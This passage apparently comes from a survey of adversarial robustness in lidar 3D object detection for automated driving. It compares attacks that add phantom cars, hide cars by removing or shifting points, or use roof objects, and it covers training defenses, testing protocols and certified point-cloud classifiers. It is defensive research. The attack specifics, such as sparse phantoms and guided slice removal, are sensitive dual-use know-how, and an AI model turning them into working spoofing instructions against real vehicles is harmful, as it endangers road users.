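Adversarial training reduced the share of hidden cars from 43.15 to 3.57 per cent, but it reduced the share of attacks that created a false object only from 11.77 to 7.53 per cent. Tu and colleagues trace the remaining false objects partly to how the detector matches pixels with lidar points, which retraining on attacks does not correct. A point far behind the mesh can be matched with a pixel that shows the mesh, and then carry the mesh's features to a distant, empty part of the scene.

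### Deforming cars along the line of sight

An attack can also leave the number of points unchanged and slide them towards or away from the sensor. Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021), in *3D-VField*, used this for training. They filled a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, 20 centimetres apart, and optimised the arrows so that cars deformed by them would escape a trained PointPillars. Before moving a point, the method projects each nearby arrow v onto the direction u of the point's laser ray:

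r = (v · u) u

An arrow therefore has its full effect when it points along the ray and none when it points sideways. The method combines the two nearest arrows to keep the surface smooth, and limits each arrow to 30 centimetres. Lehner and colleagues learned separate grids for 12 orientations of the car relative to the sensor, with six variants of each. During training they deformed one car per frame.

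The learned deformations hid 63.4 per cent of cars from a normally trained PointPillars and 21.8 per cent after training on them, while AP on clean KITTI frames stayed at 77.1. After training on unlearned deformations instead, the attack still hid 60.0 per cent. With roof objects, by contrast, random examples produced most of the gain in robustness. One likely reason for the difference is that the unlearned deformations were too mild, since they hid only about 10 per cent of cars from the normally trained detector.

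The method was mainly meant to improve detection of unfamiliar cars, and it did that too. A PointPillars detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo scored 40.86 AP with normal training and 44.61 when trained with the deformations. On damaged cars of rare types in a simulated dataset, its score rose from 22.48 to 30.37. Training on free shifts of up to 30 centimetres, optimised separately for every point, lowered the Waymo score to 39.86.

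The ray constraint alone does not appear to explain this difference. Learned arrows with no constraints scored 40.95 on Waymo, and restricting them to the rays raised the score only to 41.03. The score reached 44.61 only when Lehner and colleagues added smoothing. They did not test smoothing without the ray constraint, so the two may work only in combination.

The results depend heavily on how many cars are deformed and by how much. Deforming half the cars in each frame lowered the Waymo score to 39.60, below that of normal training. Deforming all of them lowered AP on KITTI to 59.30, because the training data then contained no ordinary cars. Raising the deformation limit to 60 centimetres made the attack stronger but reduced AP on KITTI by 1.7 per cent. A later paper, *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023), applies the same method to segmentation.

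### Using the view from the sensor

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* changes the detector's architecture to counter phantom objects. It starts from the finding that 60 false points could make a detector report a car 5 to 8 metres ahead, where a real one returns about 2,000. This is possible because a real car may return very few points when another vehicle blocks most of it. Detectors learn to accept such sparse cars, but they don't check whether anything is in the way. An attacker can therefore copy the sparse pattern of a mostly hidden car and place it on an open road. With 60 points, this worked more than 80 per cent of the time on three kinds of detector, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the network.

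The missing information is easy to see in the front view, a range image from the sensor's position. A real car close ahead fills a solid patch of the image, while a sparse phantom leaves gaps through which the laser reaches the road or the buildings behind. Some earlier detectors combined the front view with a 3D representation, but they remained vulnerable because the 3D features dominated.

Sequential view fusion (SVF) first runs a segmentation network on the front view. The detector then combines the network's output with the 3D representation, which makes it more likely to use the information about occlusion. SVF reduced the average attack success rate from about 80 per cent to about 2.3 per cent, reportedly with no loss of normal performance. A separate check for occlusion errors, added to unmodified detectors, reduced the rate to 5.5 per cent.

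The paper also tested SVF against white-box and adaptive attackers and found it resilient to both. But its threat model allows at most 200 points within 10 degrees, and lasers have since injected far more. A phantom with as many points as a real car has no gaps to show that it is fake, and if it blocks the returns behind it, its occlusion is also correct. The 2.3 per cent figure therefore applies to sparse phantoms and is probably a poor guide to how SVF would handle the 500-point car.

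### Which success rates can be compared

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, set out a standard protocol for roof objects and reran the 2020 attack on five detectors. They define the success rate as the relative drop in mAP, whereas Tu and colleagues counted the cars that disappeared.

The table gives the drop on KITTI when the detector's boxes have to match in all three dimensions.

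| Object on the roof | PointPillars | PointRCNN | PV-RCNN | Voxel-RCNN | SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sphere | 26.3% | 15.3% | 21.5% | 11.2% | 9.6% |
| 2020 attack, rerun | 36.3% | 22.4% | 7.0% | 21.5% | 12.7% |
| New attack | 44.3% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 17.2% |

A plain sphere caused most of the damage that the 2020 attack did to PointPillars, and it damaged PV-RCNN more than the attack did. Any test of a defense should therefore include an unoptimised object, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of carrying any cargo.

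In many of these failures, the detector also probably still found the car but made its box too tall by including the cargo. When Cheng and colleagues compared the boxes only from above, which ignores their height, the new attack's effect on PointPillars fell from 44.3 to 23.6 per cent. An automated vehicle would still brake for a car whose box is too tall.

The 2020 paper also evaluated boxes in bird's-eye view, and reported that the mesh hid 57.5 per cent of cars from PointPillars. In the rerun, mAP fell by 12.2 per cent. The different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since a detector that misses over half of its cars should lose a similar share of its average precision. The two teams also used different detector weights and different car models to locate the roof.

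Cheng and colleagues tested no defenses, so there is still no common scale for comparing the retrained detectors. Results before and after training can be fairly compared within one paper, but the 10.8 per cent from 2020 cannot be fairly ranked against the 21.8 per cent for 3D-VField or the 2.3 per cent for SVF. Those attacks differ in the points they move, their goals and the detectors they target.

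### Choosing what to train on

Random roof objects are the obvious place to start because they take little compute, need no attack during training, and did not reduce PIXOR's clean accuracy. Adversarial meshes are worth adding if the remaining few percentage points matter. Deforming one car per frame also appears safe, at least with a 30-centimetre limit. In both cases, the engineer should apply occlusion and optimise a new attack against the finished detector.

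Changes in an object's shape seem to cause only moderate problems. After adversarial training, five of the six everyday objects in the 2020 tests hid between 4.9 and 11.4 per cent of cars, about the same as the free-form mesh. The sixth, a canoe, hid 18.7 per cent. It was 3.5 metres long, while the free-form mesh could be no longer than 1.4 metres, so changes in size may cause more problems than changes in shape. The 2021 attack was also stronger with a larger mesh.

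Mist and smoke differ much more from a rigid object. In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) sprayed water in front of a parked car, which removed around 60 per cent of the car's points. When they added simulated mist or smoke to cars in KITTI and nuScenes, most detectors missed more than 80 per cent of the cars. They also trained PV-RCNN with mist and call the result more robust, but they tested it only on clean frames, so it is unknown whether training with mist protects against mist on the road, or whether training with roof objects would help at all.

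Changing an attack's position can take it outside the training data. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes the frustum attack, which places a few tens of false points in line with a real object. The attack compromised lidar-only and camera-lidar detectors without any knowledge of the network. Training on a mesh on a roof does not prepare a detector for this attack. Training on shifted points also gives little protection against added points. When Lehner and colleagues added 10 per cent more points at random inside the cars' boxes, AP fell to 65.27 with normal training and to 65.86 with training on their deformations.

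Training on injected points can work when the test uses the same kind of injection. In *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, estimating which parts of a scene a lidar can see. Injecting 100 to 150 points lowered the precision of conventional methods by 18 to 60 per cent. Networks trained on such attacks kept their precision, but recall on nuScenes was 0.77, compared with 0.84 for a network trained and tested on clean data. A network trained only on clean data became noticeably less certain under attack, so a drop in certainty could warn of attacks missing from the training set.

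For a lidar detector, the equivalent would be to render phantom cars into the training frames and leave them unlabeled. Unlike training on roof objects, this can produce conflicting labels. If a phantom matches a real car point for point, the same pattern is labeled in some frames and unlabeled in others, and the detector can reject the phantom only by missing some real cars. The training phantoms should therefore keep the flaws of measured attacks, such as the scatter of individual points and the jumps of the whole pattern between frames. A detector that processes one frame at a time can use only the scatter.

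## Testing a defended detector

The order of the tests matters because a fault at one step can make the later results meaningless. The tester first scores the detector on clean frames and then attacks it within the written budget. The tester next runs attacks that use full knowledge of the defense and attacks developed on other models, and finally sorts the failures by type. The undefended detector should go through the same steps for comparison.

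| Step | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean frames | Distant or small objects disappear, or alarms go off without an attack | The defense discards real evidence |
| Attacks within the budget | Attacked scores exceed clean ones, or a larger budget does less damage | The attack is failing |
| Adaptive attacks | Damage jumps once the attacker knows the defense | The defense depended on secrecy |
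| Transferred attacks | An attack made on another model does more damage than the direct one | The direct attack was weak |
| Failures by type | mAP stays level while phantoms or missed targets multiply | The average hides the failure |

### Clean frames

Testers should split clean scores by class and distance, because a defense can make the detector miss most distant pedestrians with little effect on mAP. If the defense raises alarms, they should also count the alarms on clean frames. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) tested a defense that looks for the empty shadow behind a hidden object. The defense raised false alarms in 4,561 of 7,481 clean KITTI scenes (61 per cent), often because it mistook sparse background for a shadow. At that rate, a lidar running at ten frames a second would set off about six false alarms every second. The researchers had to write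 their own version of the defense, so the original may do better.

### Nine detectors in ATLAS

The largest test with a physical attack budget is *ATLAS*. It contains twelve attacked versions of Waymo's validation recordings, which cover 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. The twelve versions total more than 460,000 point clouds, and each alternates between 32 clean frames and 32 attacked frames. Zhang and colleagues used it to test nine detectors without spoofing defenses, so their results are a baseline for defended detectors.

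Each phantom is a recording of a real vehicle from elsewhere in the dataset, inserted with 100 to 200, 300 to 500 or 500 to 1,000 points. Some phantoms keep the same position relative to the victim's vehicle, as if the attacker were driving alongside, while others stay at a fixed place on the road. The removal attacks remove points from a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real vehicle, at the rates measured on the AT128.

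The injection columns below are for phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points. CenterPoint-4f, MSF and PTT combine several frames, and LoGoNet also uses cameras.

| Detector | Frames used | Clean mAP | mAP, stationary phantom | ASR, moving phantom | ASR, stationary phantom | ASR, 20° removal | ASR, 60° removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
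| LoGoNet | 1 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
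| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

MSF-8f detected the stationary phantom in 54 per cent of attempts, but its mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. The drop is small because the phantom is one false box among many true ones, and about half the frames contain no attack. Suppose a detector correctly finds 15 vehicles in every frame. Over 100 frames it produces 1,500 true boxes, and the attack adds about 27 false ones, which lowers precision from 100 to about 98 per cent. The mAP also averages in the scores for pedestrians and cyclists, which hardly change. Someone who tested a defense by mAP alone would therefore miss that this detector needs one.

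Raising the confidence threshold would remove only some of the phantoms, because for most detectors at least a fifth of those detected scored above 0.7. LoGoNet also uses cameras, but they didn't protect it, even though the phantom exists only in the lidar data. Its network uses the images to enrich the lidar features and doesn't check whether the two sensors agree.

When the removal attack deleted every point in a sector 20 degrees wide, nearly every detector missed nearly every target. This result confirms that the test works, since a detector that still found cars with no points would be getting its information from somewhere it shouldn't. The attack success rate was lower at 10 degrees, between 0.68 and 0.90, probably because a car can be wider than the sector. A car 4.5 metres long, seen from the side at 20 metres, covers about 13 degrees.

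At 60 degrees about 10 per cent of the points survive, so a car with 500 points would keep about 50. PTT still found half of its targets at that angle, while CenterPoint and PHiM found about a quarter. Here too mAP understates the damage. At 20 degrees PTT missed 99 per cent of its targets, but its mAP was still 71.4.

### Why better detectors accept more phantoms

When Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine detectors by resistance to removal and to injection, those that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with an R² of 0.87 between the rankings. Detectors with higher clean scores generally did better against removal and worse against injection.

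Their preferred explanation is ground-truth sampling. This augmentation copies the points of labelled cars and pastes them into other training frames, often without removing the points that each car would have hidden. Reporting each pasted car lowers the detector's training loss. An attacker who injects a recorded car does almost the same thing, so a detector that has learned well from pasted cars may also accept injected ones. This explanation is plausible, and it would apply to many architectures because the augmentation is common.

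The evidence for it is indirect. Zhang and colleagues added a memory module, Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), to PHiM, which processes a scan one angular sector at a time. LOT predicts which cells of the next sector will contain objects, averages the prediction with the current observation, and drops voxels with low confidence. They trained PHiM with and without LOT on a twentieth of the Waymo training data and tested both versions on a fifth of the attacked data.

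LOT lowered the ASR of removal attacks at 60 degrees from 0.868 to 0.823. It raised the ASR of injection attacks in five of the six settings, and the average increase over all six was 2.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors building up over time cannot explain the increase, because the module works within a single frame, so ground-truth sampling is the more likely cause. But the experiment did not vary ground-truth sampling, and ruling out one form of memory error leaves many other explanations. The module also raised clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, so the two versions differed in general accuracy.

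One of those other explanations is the scoring rule, which counts a box only if its IoU with the phantom or target is at least 0.7. A detector that places its boxes more accurately will score worse on injection and better on removal, even if it is no more likely than the others to output a box for a phantom. Recomputing both rates at an IoU of 0.3 would show how much of the pattern comes from the scoring rule.

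The number of frames seems to matter as well. CenterPoint-4f is CenterPoint with four frames stacked into one cloud, which can give a stationary phantom up to four times as many points. Stacking raised the ASR from 0.32 to 0.45. DSVT is much more accurate than CenterPoint-4f but uses a single frame, and its ASR was only 0.37. MSF and PTT both start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes, so four of the nine detectors share a first stage and the correlation rests on fewer than nine independent cases. Accuracy may still matter, since among the single-frame detectors the ASR for moving phantoms ranged from 0.10 for CenterPoint to 0.28 for DSVT.

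### The ablation that would settle it

The direct test is to train the same detector on the full dataset with and without ground-truth sampling, then run the same injections on both. A third version should paste objects with correct occlusion, to separate the effect of pasting from the effect of impossible geometry. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the differences in the LOT experiment were only a few points.

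If ground-truth sampling is the main cause, the ASR should fall clearly in the version without it. Clean accuracy will probably fall too, so the tester should also compare checkpoints with similar clean scores. If the only cause is the impossible geometry that sampling creates, the ASR should fall about as much in the version with correct occlusion. That would be slightly surprising, since the phantoms in *ATLAS* have correct occlusion.

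It would also help to compare the ASR with the detection rate for real cars that have the same number of points at the same distance. If the detector finds 60 per cent of those cars, an ASR of 0.54 means that it detects phantoms almost as often. Changing the augmentation would then do little to lower the ASR without also making the detector miss more real cars.

All of these attacks are simulated, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests with spoofing hardware to future work. Their method replays the recorded points without the 10-centimetre scatter and 35-centimetre jumps that Sato and colleagues measured. Those errors might make a phantom easier to reject, or at least reduce its overlap with the intended box.

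### Attacks that use knowledge of the defense

An adaptive attack runs the whole defended system, including any filter, each time it evaluates a change to the point cloud, and it averages the results over any random steps. This test showed that the fixed rotation that had seemed to protect PointPillars was not an effective defense.

An attacker who can remove only a limited number of points can also adapt by choosing where to remove them. *ATLAS* centres its sector on the target and removes points from it evenly. You et al. instead divided each target into vertical slices one degree wide and looked for the slices that the detector relies on most. They moved an object's points to their true positions in 25 steps, computed the gradient at each step, and summed the gradients to estimate each point's contribution. They then combined these estimates over many scenes into a map of a typical car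 seen from above, which they could reuse without further access to the network.

With 20 slices, the guided attack hid 96.55 per cent of cars on nuScenes, while two simulated versions of earlier laser attacks hid 78.29 and 73.47 per cent. Ten well-chosen slices were as effective as 20 centred ones. On KITTI, the guided attack hid 97 per cent of pedestrians with three slices, compared with about 74 per cent for the earlier attacks. A detector that passes a test with evenly removed points may therefore fail when the same number of points is removed from better-chosen places. The narrowest sector in Sato and colleagues' laser measurements was 10 degrees wide, so it is unclear whether an attacker could remove single slices on the road. Aiming errors of up to 5 degrees had little effect in simulation.

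Training changes which points a detector relies on, so the tester should recompute the map for the defended detector.

Before concluding that a defense has stopped an attack taken from another paper, the tester should reproduce the attack's published result on a detector from that paper. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a genetic algorithm to place points within 20 centimetres of a target, and reported success rates of up to 90 per cent against chosen targets. When Chandorkar and colleagues used the attack on four detectors, average precision typically fell by less than 2.6 per cent. The two figures were bound to differ because they measure different things, but the gap is very wide, and the set-ups may differ too. Chandorkar and colleagues describe the noise as universal, whereas Chen and colleagues optimised the points for a target.

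### Attacks made on other models

In a transfer test, the tester computes an attack on one network and feeds the attacked frames to another, the target. The attack doesn't use the target's gradients, so it should normally do less damage than a direct attack. If it does more, the direct attack failed to find the most damaging changes to the frames.

In their KITTI study, Zhang and colleagues tried this with shifts of up to 10 centimetres, taken from other detectors, a segmentation network, and detectors trained on Waymo. The table gives the lowest mAP ratio for each source. The direct, segmentation and Waymo columns cover three gradient methods, and the column for other detectors covers only the strongest of them.

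| Target | Direct | Other detectors | Segmentation network | Detectors trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.80% | 49.77% | 41.92% | 84.03% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80.24% | 58.47% | 54.63% | 47.80% |
| PDV | 48.93% | 59.69% | 54.97% | 66.34% |
| Part-A² | 75.11% | 52.59% | 44.06% | 59.75% |
| PointPillars | 7.28% | 80.48% | 76.56% | 90.69% |
| PV-RCNN | 46.02% | 50.65% | 37.68% | 78.12% |
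| 3DSSD | 19.07% | 55.52% | 52.69% | 37.07% |
| PointRCNN | 14.44% | 56.67% | 51.68% | 40.60% |

SECOND's 49.77 per cent comes from adversarial examples made on PointRCNN, and examples made on the segmentation network, PointNet++, did even more damage, so the direct attack on SECOND was clearly weak. The transferred examples probably worked better because PointRCNN and PointNet++ work on raw points, so voxels do not distort their gradients. Direct attacks were also weak on Voxel-RCNN and Part-A². On PointPillars and the two raw-point detectors, direct attacks did by far the most damage, as expected.

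The same warning sign appeared when the attacker deleted 2 per cent of the points. Every other detector lost the most mAP when the deleted points were the ones that mattered most to PDV. PointRCNN kept 68.49 per cent of its mAP when the attack used PointRCNN's own gradients, but only 43.85 per cent when it used PDV's. Averaged over the eight detectors, the share of mAP kept was 62.5 per cent with each detector's own gradients and 49.0 per cent with PDV's.

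Adding points gave a similar result. Points chosen using PDV did more damage than the direct attack to six of the other seven detectors. Part-A², for example, fell to 75.80 per cent with these points, compared with 92.58 per cent under the direct attack.

Zhang and colleagues report these transfers only for normally trained detectors. The adversarially trained SECOND, which scored higher under attack than on clean data, was therefore not tested on the examples from PointRCNN or the segmentation network. That test would have been an easy way to check whether it had become robust.

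### Are voxels sturdier than pillars?

Zhang and colleagues found voxel detectors generally more robust than raw-point detectors and PointPillars, even after the transfer tests, but they warn that weak attacks make the comparison inconclusive. Chandorkar and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that large voxel detectors are more susceptible to shifted points than pillar detectors are. The table lists the losses from both studies. For KITTI, it gives the loss of mAP under direct attack, and the voxel detectors are SECOND, Voxel-RCNN, PDV and Part-A². For nuScenes, it gives the loss of average precision for cars, and the voxel detectors are CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D.

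| Attack | Dataset | Voxel detectors | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points shifted | KITTI | 20–51% | 93% |
| Points shifted | nuScenes | 39–66% | 10% |
| Points added | KITTI | 7–36% | 10% |
| Points added | nuScenes | 4–8% | 85% |
| Points removed | KITTI | 32–52% | 35% |
| Points removed | nuScenes | 15–21% | 26% |

PointPillars was the weakest detector against shifts in one study and the strongest in the other. Against added points, it ranked near the middle in one study and was by far the worst in the other.

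Much of this comes from the attacks. The KITTI shifts follow the gradient of the whole detection loss, a method that works poorly through voxels but very well through the offset features that PointPillars computes. The nuScenes shifts are designed to lower the confidence of each detection. The injection attacks also differ, since the one on KITTI adds points only near influential existing points. Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the pillar detectors' weakness to their coarse cells. A few added points can change the summary of a whole pillar. The datasets and detectors differ too, so how much each factor contributes is not yet known.

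Ranking detectors by their worst result across all the attacks is fairer. On KITTI, including transferred shifts, SECOND, Voxel-RCNN, PDV and Part-A² lose between 51 and 58 per cent of their mAP under their worst shifting attack, and PointPillars loses 93. Under the worst of the four main attacks on nuScenes, PointPillars loses 85 per cent, CenterPoint 66, FocalFormer3D 39 and a newer pillar detector 32. PointPillars ranks last on both datasets, but the newer pillar detector ranks first on nuScenes, so the pillar encoding itself is probably not the problem. On Waymo, CenterPoint loses 91 per cent under shifts and FocalFormer3D loses 89, so their order may also change with the dataset, and this evidence doesn't justify choosing an encoding for security.

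### Sorting the failures

The final step is to count phantoms, missed objects and badly placed boxes separately. The attacks by Chandorkar and colleagues mostly hid objects, but many of the remaining boxes had the wrong heading, which could cause the planning software to predict the wrong path for another vehicle. A success rate based only on missed objects would leave out these heading errors.

Distance matters because a vehicle has less time to react when its detector misses a nearby object. Objects are usually easier to hide farther away. At about 25 metres, You and colleagues hid 94.5 per cent of cars with only five slices. Chandorkar and colleagues found that shifts did about as much damage to objects within 20 metres as to those farther away, so a good average at long range doesn't show that the nearest objects are safe.

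Tests should also report how the miss rate changes during and after an attack. In the first frame of a 40-degree removal attack, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47 per cent of targets, although its other three frames were still clean. The rate rose to about 90 per cent once all four frames were attacked, then fell to about 15 per cent in the first clean frame after the attack. PTT recovered just as quickly, although almost all of its 32-frame history still came from attacked frames. Both detectors rely mainly on the current frame, so earlier clean frames provide only limited protection when an attack begins.

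An average ASR doesn't show how long each failure lasts. If each attack covers 32 consecutive frames, an ASR of 0.5 could mean that the phantom appears in every second frame, or in all 32 frames of half the attacks. Tracking software might discard the flickering phantom, but one that persists for three seconds could make the vehicle brake. The tester should report the longest unbroken run of failures in each attack alongside the average.

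## Certificates for point-cloud classifiers

Most certificates for point-cloud classifiers are obtained by classifying many altered copies of the same cloud and taking a vote. The winning label's lead determines how large an attack can be while still being guaranteed not to change the result. The copies can be altered by adding random noise, removing most of the points or applying a random rotation, and each method gives a guarantee against a different kind of attack.

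### Gaussian smoothing

Let X be the list of the 3n coordinates of a cloud's n points. Gaussian smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. Let p₁ be the probability that the base classifier assigns this label to a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up.

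Suppose an attacker shifts the points by δ₁, …, δₙ. The budget for this defense is the total distance, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts:

‖δ‖ = √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²)

The noisy copies of the clean cloud and of the attacked cloud form two bell-shaped distributions whose centres lie ‖δ‖ apart. If ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ, the two overlap heavily, so the votes cannot differ much. In the worst case, p₁ falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ) and p₂ rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The two become equal when ‖δ‖ reaches

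R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

No attack with a total distance below R can change the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived this radius in 2019 in work on images, and it holds for any base classifier. If only p₁ is known, setting p₂ to its maximum, 1 − p₁, gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.999, R is 0.5 × 3.09, or about 1.55. R is in ModelNet40's units, in which each object fits into a cube with sides of length 2. If the attacker moves all 1,024 points of an object equally far, each can move 1.55/√1024, or about 0.048. For a car 4.5 metres long, scaled to fill the cube, that is about 11 centimetres. If the attacker moves only one point, that point can move the full 1.55, or about 3.5 metres on the same car.

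### From total distance to moved points

A laser doesn't nudge points by a few centimetres. To compare smoothing with defenses that count attacked points, Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, convert the radius into a number of points that may move anywhere. (This Zhang belongs to neither the ATLAS team nor the KITTI team.) The longest possible move is the diagonal of the cube, 2√3, whose square is 12. Moving t points by that much gives a total distance of √(12t), so the radius covers

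t = ⌊R² / 12⌋

points, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, R² is about 2.4 and R²/12 is 0.2, so the certificate covers zero points.

Using more noisy copies would hardly help. To cover one point, R has to reach 3.46, which at σ = 0.5 requires p₁ to be within about two parts in a trillion of 1. Confirming such a probability would take more than four trillion copies, even if every one got the right label. Both papers report 0 per cent certified accuracy for smoothing against moved points, but any classifier would have scored 0 at their noise levels (0.5 and 0.25) with 10,000 copies per object.

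Smoothing does much better on the total-distance budget it was designed for. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) tested it on ModelNet40 with noise between 0.05 and 0.25 and certified total distances of up to 0.8 while keeping fairly high accuracy. Its certificates also hold when the attacker reorders the points, since the classifier ignores their order. Smoothing cannot cover attacks that add or delete points, because the noise requires a fixed number of points.

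### Voting over random subsamples

PointGuard, by Liu and colleagues, discards most of the point cloud before classifying it. It draws k of the n points at random without replacement, classifies them, and repeats with a new draw. If k is small, most subsamples contain none of the attacker's points.

Suppose the attacker adds r points. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k points out of n, the probability that a subsample of the attacked cloud contains no false point is

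q = C(n, k) / C(n + r, k)

Given that a subsample contains no false point, it is simply a random subsample of the clean cloud, so it gives the winning label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, as before. For the other subsamples the proof assumes the worst, which is that all of them vote for the runner-up. The winning label then has a share of at least q·p₁, and the runner-up at most q·p₂ + (1 − q). The label stays the same if

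q·p₁ > q·p₂ + (1 − q), or equivalently p₁ − p₂ > 1/q − 1

If the clean vote is unanimous, the left side of the second inequality is 1 and the condition becomes q > 1/2, so the subsamples without false points must form a majority. With 2,048 points and k = 16, q is 0.501 for 90 added points and falls below one half for 91. The limit for a unanimous vote is roughly 0.69·n/k added points.

The other operations need a second probability, q′ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k), the chance that a subsample of the clean cloud avoids r particular points. An attacker who deletes r points removes every subsample that contained any of them, all of which may have voted for the winner. An attacker who modifies r points also replaces those subsamples with new ones that may all vote for the runner-up, so the winner's lead can shrink by twice as many votes.

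| Operation on r points | Lead p₁ − p₂ must exceed | Largest r for 10,000 unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1/q − 1 | 90 |
| Modification | 2(1 − q′) | 86 |
| Deletion | 1 − q′ | about 630 |

The last column is for 2,048 points, 40 classes and k = 16. When an attacker mixes the operations, Liu and colleagues measure the size of the attack as the number of points in the larger of the two clouds minus the number the clouds share. A modification therefore counts once, and the phantom car with 70 additions and 430 modifications counts as 500, although 930 points appear in only one of the two clouds. Mixed attacks have the same limit as modifications.

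### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly, because 2,048 points have about 4 × 10³⁹ subsamples of 16. PointGuard draws 10,000 of them and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to replace p₁ with a lower bound and p₂ with an upper bound. The lower bound is the smallest value of p₁ that would not make the observed count too improbable.

Liu and colleagues allow a total error of 0.0001 and divide it among the 40 classes, or 0.0000025 each. If the classifier gives all 10,000 subsamples the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is the value of p for which p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0000025, or 0.9987. If it labels 8,000 "car" and 1,000 "van", the lower bound for "car" is about 0.781 and the upper bound for "van" is about 0.115. The certificate then covers 66 added points, compared with 68 if the observed shares were exact. If the two bounds overlap, the defense abstains.

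The base classifier must train on subsamples too. A classifier trained on complete objects often misclassifies 16-point subsamples, even without an attack. This splits the vote, and a smaller lead for the winning class gives a smaller certificate. Liu and colleagues therefore drew a new subsample of each training object every time they used it, which substantially raised certified accuracy.

A smaller k makes it less likely that a subsample contains a false point, but it also gives the classifier fewer points to use. With k = 16 and PointNet as the base classifier, PointGuard reached 69.7 per cent certified accuracy on ModelNet40 against an attacker who modifies any 30 points. Undefended PointNet scored 0 per cent under an actual attack of that size.

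The purifier DUP-Net scored 76.1, 67.7 and 57.7 per cent against an attack that deleted 50, 100 and 150 points. PointGuard's certified accuracy for the same numbers of deletions was 73.4, 64.3 and 53.5 per cent. A stronger attack deleting as many points could lower DUP-Net's scores but could not push PointGuard's accuracy below the certified values. That guarantee is worth scoring three or four percentage points lower against a weak attack.

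Liu and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight. For any larger attack, there is some base classifier with the same vote shares for which the vote would change or tie. A better certificate for the same vote would require knowledge of the particular network.

### Splitting the cloud with a hash

PointCert, by Zhang and colleagues, removes the randomness. It divides the cloud into m groups that share no points, classifies each group separately, and takes a vote. To assign a point to a group, PointCert writes the point's coordinates as text and applies MD5, a hash function that turns any text into a number that looks random. It then divides that number by m and uses the remainder as the group number. It ignores the point's position in the list because an attacker could change the order.

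Adding or deleting a point changes only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Modifying a point can change two, because the old coordinates may belong to one group and the new ones to another. Let τ be the number of votes that one attacked point can change, so τ = 1 for additions and deletions and τ = 2 for modifications and mixed attacks. With t attacked points, the winner's count M₁ can fall by τt, and the runner-up's count M₂ can rise by τt. The label therefore stays the same if

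M₁ − τt ≥ M₂ + τt + b, which gives t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂ − b) / 2τ⌋

PointCert resolves ties in favor of the class with the lower number, so the tie-breaker b is 0 if the winner has the lower number and 1 if the runner-up does.

Suppose 300 groups vote for "car" and 60 for "van", and "van" would win a tie. For additions, t is ⌊239/2⌋, or 119. If each addition switches one vote from "car" to "van", the count after 119 additions is 181 to 179, and one more makes it 180 to 180, which "van" wins. For modifications, t is ⌊239/4⌋, or 59. If "car" would win a tie, t is 120 for additions and 60 for modifications.

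PointCert's proof holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and chooses coordinates that send each false point to the most damaging group, because it assumes that every false point reaches a different group and changes that group's vote. Moving a point by a millimetre changes the coordinate text that is hashed, and usually the point's group, so a slight shift of all the points counts as modifying all of them. PointCert therefore offers no guarantee against such shifts. Gaussian smoothing does, but it doesn't cover the added and deleted points that PointCert covers.

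The guarantee is deterministic, which matters when a system makes many decisions. PointGuard's certificates may be wrong for up to one object in 10,000. If a vehicle classified 20 objects in each of ten frames a second, that would allow one wrong certificate every 50 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that fixing PointGuard's random seed doesn't solve the problem, because one added point can then affect every subsample in the worst case.

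### What lies behind 79 per cent and zero

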